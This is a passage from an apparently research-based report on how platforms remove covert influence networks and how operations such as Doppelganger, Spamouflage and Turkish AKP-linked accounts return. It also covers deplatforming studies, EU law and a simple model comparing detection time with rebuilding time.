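Outside researchers used to do part of this work. DiResta, who worked at the Stanford Internet Observatory, writes that it published more than 70 analyses of takedowns and coordinated operations from 2019 to 2024. After Meta's 2023 takedown, for example, the observatory found accounts on X that X had either missed or not removed, and Meta could not see X's records. The observatory has since closed, which DiResta attributes to political pressure. The US government also defunded the Global Engagement Center, the State Department unit that countered foreign propaganda.

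Researchers have also lost much of their access to X's data, but they have found ways around it. Warren and Linvill explain one in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026). Commercial tools that track online discussion still count the posts containing a given word, even when they don't supply the posts. The Clemson team used these counts to follow 11 invented stories about Zelensky from Storm-1516, the operation behind the yacht rumor. Each story contained a word that people rarely used alongside his name, such as "Cartier", so the researchers could count how often the two appeared together before and after the story's release.

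In the week after a story appeared, an average of about 8% of all X posts about Zelensky mentioned it. Some of these posts presumably mocked or corrected the story, so the figure measures attention, not belief. A story that gets this much attention in its first week has had much of its effect before X would have acted on a list like Meta's.

The method works only if researchers already know what to count. Linvill could look for the data center posts because X's screenshots showed an obscure hashtag. He couldn't have found a quiet network that used ordinary words about electricity prices. Almost no one outside a platform's own staff could find such a network now.

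It is harder to show that losing these groups has slowed removals. Nobody has published comparable removal times from before and after, and X was slow to act on Meta's lists even while the Stanford group was still working. The researchers clearly provided an independent check on how much a network had mattered. The State Department seems to want some of this capacity back, since DiResta notes that one of its contractors has advertised for people to map bot networks and analyze foreign propaganda.

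### What EU law requires

The Digital Services Act regulates a platform's service as a whole and sets no deadline for removing a particular network. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess each year how their services could harm elections and public debate, including through fake accounts and automated manipulation, and take reasonable steps to reduce the risk. They must also pay for independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

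A platform can therefore break the law by having a poor system, but one network that stays up for a year is not by itself a violation. The act also does not require a platform to respond when another platform identifies accounts on its service. The Alliance for Securing Democracy supports the duties to monitor and report but warns that companies will remain badly prepared if each looks only at its own platform. The heaviest duties do not apply to the smallest services, which leaves a gap when operators move their followers between platforms.

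The act's public database doesn't fill that gap because it records single moderation decisions without showing which ones belonged to the same network. Truong and colleagues used those records to measure median delays of 4 to 198 days for illegal posts. The act's provision on research may help more. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. If access improves, outsiders could at least measure how long networks last on the largest platforms.

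### The objection from free expression

Many American conservatives see the arrangements that platforms, researchers and officials built after 2016 as a way for the government to silence people without passing a law. Sarah Rogers, the State Department's under secretary for public diplomacy, made this charge about the 2020 election in 2026, saying that documents from the Global Engagement Center showed "censorship-by-proxy" through the Election Integrity Partnership, a research project that the Stanford Internet Observatory started.

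DiResta helped run the partnership, so she is defending her own work, but others can check her count because a congressional committee had already released the documents in full. The center sent the partnership 15 tips relevant to the election, 13 of which mentioned foreign state media. The researchers thought nine were worth passing to a platform. The platforms made their own decisions and ignored some of them. None of the tips included a request to remove anything.

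That answers the claim that officials were ordering removals, but a company may still feel pressure from a government that regulates it, even when a tip contains no request. This worry is strongest for false claims by real citizens, which platforms have to judge by their content, and weaker for covert networks, where the offense is deception about who is speaking. A Chinese contractor posing as an Ohio mother, for example, has little claim to be heard as one. But a platform acting quickly can still suspend a genuine movement by mistake, as Meta did with No Kings.

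Exposing a network can also harm legitimate speech. In June 2026, a House committee asked the FBI and the White House to brief lawmakers on foreign campaigns against data centers. Its letter cited an estimate that opposition had delayed or obstructed about $45.8 billion of projects in Virginia alone. Jim Prosser, a former head of communications at Twitter, complained to Axios that technology investors were using talk of a Chinese operation to dismiss a concern shared by politicians of both parties. DiResta fears the same. She writes that politicians had already inflated 200 accounts within a larger network to 200,000 accounts manufacturing opposition, and compares this to some on the left blaming "Russian bots" after 2016. OpenAI and X both have a financial interest in data centers, which is a good reason for someone else to check their findings.

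Rogers welcomed X's announcement as a move toward exposure instead of censorship. DiResta replies that her group and the old Twitter used to provide that exposure, with far more detail than X gave. Outside researchers needn't delay a removal, because they can examine the data after the accounts are gone. On October 26, Twitter handed over its data on the six networks aimed at the 2022 midterms, and DiResta and colleagues published their analysis on November 1, a week before the vote.

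## What happens after a network is removed

A takedown stops a network's posts, but its followers stay on the platform and its operators usually keep their jobs. Researchers know about the followers mostly from cases in which platforms banned real people, and about the operators mainly from state propaganda campaigns that returned.

### Twitter's bans after January 6, 2021

Two days after the attack on the US Capitol, Twitter began removing accounts that had spread false claims about the election. It banned about 70,000, including Donald Trump's. McCabe and colleagues (2024), in *Nature*, compared how much misinformation people shared before and after the bans. According to Scimex's *Mass Twitter bans after January 6 riots reduced misinformation*, they followed 599,686 American users who had posted at least one link during the 2020 election season. The 1,361 users Twitter banned, about one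 in 440, had shared 24% of the whole group's misinformation.

The bans would therefore have cut the panel's misinformation by about a quarter even if everyone else had carried on as before. But about 26% of the remaining users had followed at least one banned account, and these followers retweeted less misinformation after the bans. *Deplatforming Accounts After the January 6th Insurrection at the US Capitol* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) reports that some people who regularly spread false claims, such as QAnon followers, left Twitter by choice. The press release on Scimex also mentions a drop of 103 tweets a day, but it doesn't give the starting level, so readers can't judge the size of the effect from that figure.

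The January 6 attack itself may explain much of the drop. It dominated the news, and Congress had just confirmed Joe Biden's victory, so many people had reasons to stop repeating claims about a stolen election. In 2016, misinformation fell as soon as Trump won, while in 2020 it stayed high until the attack, so some decline may have come even without the bans. McCabe and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't reliably measure how much of the drop the bans caused.

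Reddit offers a partial check on whether the bans changed Twitter users' politics, because its users saw the same news but not the same bans. *Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users* (Buntain and Snegovaya, 2025) compared Twitter users who had answered a political survey with similar Reddit users, judging their politics by the news sites they linked to. Immediately after the bans, Twitter users moved away from the political center by about the distance between *The Washington Post* and HuffPost, then drifted back over the following year. Reddit users immediately became less extreme, and their longer-term trend didn't change. The news alone therefore probably doesn't explain the changes on Twitter. But the study measured polarization, not misinformation, and conservatives were more likely to have left Twitter by the end.

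Broniatowski, Zhong and colleagues (2025) report a less encouraging result in *Explaining Twitter's inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic*. They sorted the accounts behind more than 400 million tweets about COVID-19 vaccines into 25 communities. After the bans, the odds that a tweet came from the community around Trump's account fell to about a seventh of what earlier trends predicted. But from March 2021, the odds rose to 3.6 times the predicted level for right-wing influencers and 2.7 times for right-wing commentators. The researchers think that when Twitter removes accounts from one community, neighboring communities can easily take over. Vaccines also became a much bigger political subject in 2021, so the increase may have had little to do with the bans, and the researchers do not claim that the bans caused it.

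### Facebook's removal of hate organizations

Thomas and Wahedi (2023), in *Disrupting hate*, could better separate the effect of a removal from the effects of other events at the time. They work at Meta, which had removed the core members of hate organizations from Facebook in six operations on different dates, several hundred accounts at a time. This let them compare people whose organization had just lost its core members with people whose organization hadn't yet. The dates depended on when investigators finished gathering evidence, not on what the audience was doing.

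Researchers counted a user as part of an organization's audience if the user had engaged with the removed members or seen more than four of their posts in the previous month. They followed a main sample of 26,359 people for 44 days. Before the removals, these people saw an average of 4.9 pieces of hateful content a day. Afterwards they saw nearly 0.5 fewer, a drop of just under 10%. The drop remained when the researchers left out everything the removed members had posted, so the audience was also seeing less hate from other people.

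The average combines two opposite early responses. People who had seen little of the organization's material saw and posted less hate after the removal, while the quarter who had seen the most saw and posted more, and engaged more with each other. This backlash faded within two months, and by the end of a longer, 73-day comparison, that quarter was also seeing and posting less hate than before. A platform that judged a removal by its first few weeks could wrongly conclude that it had made things worse.

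The main threat to this result is the George Floyd protests, which coincided with a spike in hateful content. The comparison accounts for the protests only if they affected all the audiences similarly. The six audiences had similar trends before the first removal, but six removals are a small sample. The researchers also couldn't see whether people followed the organizations to other platforms. Outsiders can't check the work because Meta doesn't release the individual-level data.

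### How far this applies to fake accounts

Both studies measured what happens when real leaders and activists disappear. These people had followers who knew and cared about them, and most covert networks have far fewer. Removing a fake persona that nobody reads can't reduce what people see. The best parallel is a persona with a loyal audience, like the Internet Research Agency's most successful accounts. Their followers might retweet less after the removal, as McCabe and colleagues' panel did.

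Backlash could also depend on whether the platform explains the removal. Followers who learn that a persona was fake may feel cheated by it instead of angry on its behalf, but if the platform removes the account without explanation, they may assume it has censored a real person. Neither study tests this.

The operator of a removed network can return under any name, but loses whatever trust the old one had earned. This is the biggest difference from banning a famous person, who needs their own name to recover an audience. Tech Policy Press' *Deplatforming Reduces Overall Attention to Online Figures* describes a study of 101 banned influencers, in which attention to them was 64% lower on Google and 43% lower on Wikipedia after a year.

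Communities of real supporters can survive a ban better than individuals do. When web companies forced the social network Parler offline in 2021, its users spent more time on other fringe sites, and their total activity on such sites did not fall significantly, according to *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users’ activity on fringe social media*. *Subdued but Unbroken* followed about 9,000 Twitter supporters of the Proud Boys, a far-right group, and found that banning the group did little to break up its supporters. These people already wanted to find each other. Accounts that one marketing firm controls have no such bond, but the firm's staff can rebuild them from a list.

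### How quickly operators return

In June 2020, Twitter announced that it had removed 7,340 accounts linked to Turkey's ruling party, the AKP. Merhi, Rajtmajer and Lee (2021), in *Information Operations in Turkey*, looked for their successors. They started with 13 accounts that had often exchanged retweets with the removed ones, collected every account that followed those 13 or that the 13 followed, and kept the 7,973 created in 2020. By December 2021, Twitter had suspended 31% of them.

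Merhi and colleagues matched 169 new accounts to removed ones, mainly by the similarity of their usernames. The operators had apparently started replacing accounts well before the announcement. In January 2020, the old accounts interacted with the new ones 530 times, mostly by retweeting them, and nearly all the old accounts had stopped posting by the end of that month. Many operators had prepared for suspension. Some profiles named a backup account, and the owner of one replacement account wrote, "you close it, I will make a new account."

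It is less certain that most of the new accounts belonged to the operation. Anyone who joined Twitter in 2020 and followed pro-government accounts could have ended up in the sample, including ordinary AKP voters. The researchers trained a language model to distinguish the removed accounts from those of ordinary Turkish users. It classed 79% of the suspended new accounts as state-linked, but also 77% of those Twitter had left up. Either Twitter missed most of the network, or the model had partly learned to recognize supporters of the government.

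Doppelganger, the Russian operation behind the fake European news sites that Meta removed in 2022, set up new sites while Meta was still investigating and blocking the old ones (Nimmo and Agranovich, 2022, *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior From China and Russia*). Within a year, Meta had blocked more than 2,000 of the operation's web addresses (Nimmo, Torrey and colleagues, 2023, *Adversarial Threat Report*). The operators hid the fake sites behind chains of redirects, first using misspelled versions of the sites' names and later using sites that were probably hacked. They also stopped trying to build audiences and replaced basic accounts as Meta removed them.

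On September 4, 2024, the US government seized 32 of Doppelganger's web addresses, according to Just Security's *Shattering Illusions*. The Justice Department argued that the operators had broken sanctions, money laundering and trademark laws. DFRLab's *Doppelganger websites persist one month following US government seizures* (2024) identified twelve replacement sites, all created within a day. They had the old names with new endings, such as .cc, and the operators had copied over the old articles. A month later, the sites were publishing at the same pace as before.

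A network that returns to its old publishing pace may not reach its old readers, who may have followed links that no longer work. DFRLab found no sign of wide engagement with the new sites, and X had suspended many of the accounts that promoted them. Persistence is also weak evidence of influence. Nimmo and colleagues point out that firms running operations for hire have a reason to continue ineffective work for as long as the client pays.

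The Chinese operation Spamouflage took longer to recover on Facebook. In August 2023, Meta removed 7,704 of the operation's Facebook accounts and 954 of its Pages, Meta's largest single takedown up to then. Elise Thomas (2023), in *Pro-CCP network ‘Spamouflage’ weaponizes Gaza conflict to spread anti-US sentiment*, found that the operation was still rebuilding there in October and November. It was using older accounts that Meta had apparently missed and new ones with AI-generated women's faces as profile pictures. It had never stopped posting on X.

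Spamouflage had little real reach to regain. Its Facebook Pages had about 560,000 followers, but Meta thought the operators had bought most of the Pages with fake followers already attached. Platforms have been removing parts of the operation since 2019, and CyberScoop's *The worst part about finding Facebook disinformation is finding it again* described its returns in 2020. DFRLab's *China-linked Spamouflage targets Tibetan parliament-in-exile elections* (2026) describes a cluster of 90 Facebook and 13 Instagram profiles still active in April 2026, with better methods but limited reach.

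| Operation | Removal | What happened next | Time to return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish accounts on Twitter | Suspensions up to early 2020 | New accounts were active alongside the old ones | No gap, if the new accounts belonged to the operators |
| Doppelganger websites | US seizure of 32 addresses, September 4, 2024 | Twelve replacements, publishing at the old pace | One day |
| Spamouflage on Facebook | Meta's takedown, August 2023 | Missed accounts and new fake ones | Still rebuilding after two to three months |
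| Russian bot farm on X | US action, July 2024 | No public account of a return | Unknown |

The bot farm in the last row had used AI from the start. Its software generated personas, many of which posed as Americans. The Russian state broadcaster RT had developed the system, and Russia's Federal Security Service operated it. In July 2024, the Justice Department (2024) announced the search of 968 X accounts and the seizure of two web addresses. X suspended the accounts that were still active, but the operators presumably kept their software and could generate more. American, Canadian and Dutch agencies published a description of how the software worked so that platforms could recognize accounts made with it.

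### The share of time a network is effective

The time an operator needs to rebuild can be compared directly with the time a platform needs to find the network. Suppose a network works at full reach for D days until a platform finds and removes it, then needs R days to regain its reach, and the cycle repeats. The share of time for which it is effective is

share = D / (D + R)

| Days until found (D) | Days to rebuild (R) | Share of time effective |
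|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 90% |
| 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 10 | 90 | 10% |

The share of time an operator has an active network depends only on the ratio of detection time to rebuilding time, so halving detection time has the same effect as doubling rebuilding time. If rebuilding takes 10 days, cutting detection time from 90 days to 45 lowers the share from 90% to 82%. Keeping detection time at 90 days but making rebuilding take 20 also lowers it to 82%. Cutting detection time to 10 days while rebuilding still takes 10 lowers the share to 50%, and making rebuilding take 90 days as well lowers it to 10%.

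AI could undo a platform's progress by shortening R. If an operator can rebuild in 10 days instead of 90, the effective share rises from 10% to 50% for a platform that takes 10 days to find the network. The platform would have to find the network in about a day to bring the share back to 10%. AI can replace personas and posts much faster than it can win back real followers, so the risk is greatest with operations that don't need followers, such as those that reply to popular accounts or pitch articles to editors.

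The formula treats a network as either fully effective or not effective at all, though real reach returns gradually. It also starts counting D only when the network is back at full reach, but a platform may spot the new accounts while they are still rebuilding. If the next removal comes d days after the first new account appears, the network is effective for only d − R days of each cycle, or never if d is at most R. With 10 days to rebuild and removal 10 days after the first new account, the share of time the network is effective is zero instead of 50%. Recognizing returning operators early therefore matters a lot, and Meta says it monitors for attempts to return by networks it has removed.

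An operator can defeat all of this by keeping spare accounts running, as the Turkish operators seem to have done. If the spare accounts already have followers, R is close to zero, and the network is effective nearly all the time, no matter how quickly the platform finds the accounts in use. To limit the network's influence, the platform has to find the spare accounts too.

### Remove now or keep watching

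An investigator who has found part of a network can remove it immediately or keep watching to find the rest. Thomas and Wahedi offer some support for waiting. They argue that removing the core members all at once leaves nobody on the platform to help those who return find each other. But they studied only removals of this kind, and they acknowledge that nobody has compared them with removing key figures over time, which might provoke less backlash.

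An incomplete removal can help a network return. Spamouflage's operators kept posting from accounts that Meta had missed while they made new ones. Watching the network for longer before removing it might have uncovered those accounts, although Meta had already traced the operation to more than 50 platforms and forums and may have had few leads left. Watching could have been more productive in the Turkish case, because the old accounts were publicly retweeting the new ones. A platform that had removed the old accounts a month earlier would have lost that lead.

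The formula gives a rough test of whether waiting is worthwhile. Waiting lengthens D, so it helps only if the more complete removal lengthens R by a larger proportion. The required increase in R is greater for networks that have been at full reach for less time. Suppose an operator can rebuild in 10 days after a partial removal, and the platform is considering waiting 15 more days. If the network has been at full reach for 90 days, waiting helps if a full removal raises the rebuilding time above about 12 days. If it has been at full reach for only 10 days, the rebuilding time would have to rise above 25 days.

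This test leaves out audience size. When a network's audience is growing, extra days online do more harm than the formula accounts for. Leaving a network up to watch it does little harm if it has almost no readers, like most of Spamouflage, unless it is harassing people, forging official emails or placing articles in the press.

An approaching election can also be reason enough to remove a network now rather than keep watching it. If an operator needs 30 days to rebuild and the election is 20 days away, removing even part of the network now keeps that part out of action until after the vote. The platform can keep looking for more accounts after it removes the ones it knows about.

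A circuit breaker on the suspected accounts' posts would limit their spread while investigators watch, but an attentive operator may notice the drop in views and move to spare accounts. Platforms can rarely choose between removing and watching a whole network, because their automated systems keep removing accounts during the investigation. Nimmo and colleagues think these removals pushed Spamouflage to post first on smaller platforms and then share the links on Facebook. This probably reduced how much of the operation Facebook's users saw, but it left Meta with less of it to watch on its own service.

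Legal action targets the people and money behind a network, which platforms can't remove. *Shattering Illusions* argues that indictments achieve little while the accused stay in countries that won't extradite them, and that sanctions work better because they make it harder to pay for things. The record so far is discouraging. American prosecutors charged 34 Chinese police employees in April 2023 over what was probably Spamouflage, four months before Meta's takedown, but the operation continued. The European Union sanctioned the two Russian firms behind Doppelganger in July 2023, and the US government was still seizing the operation's websites 14 months later.
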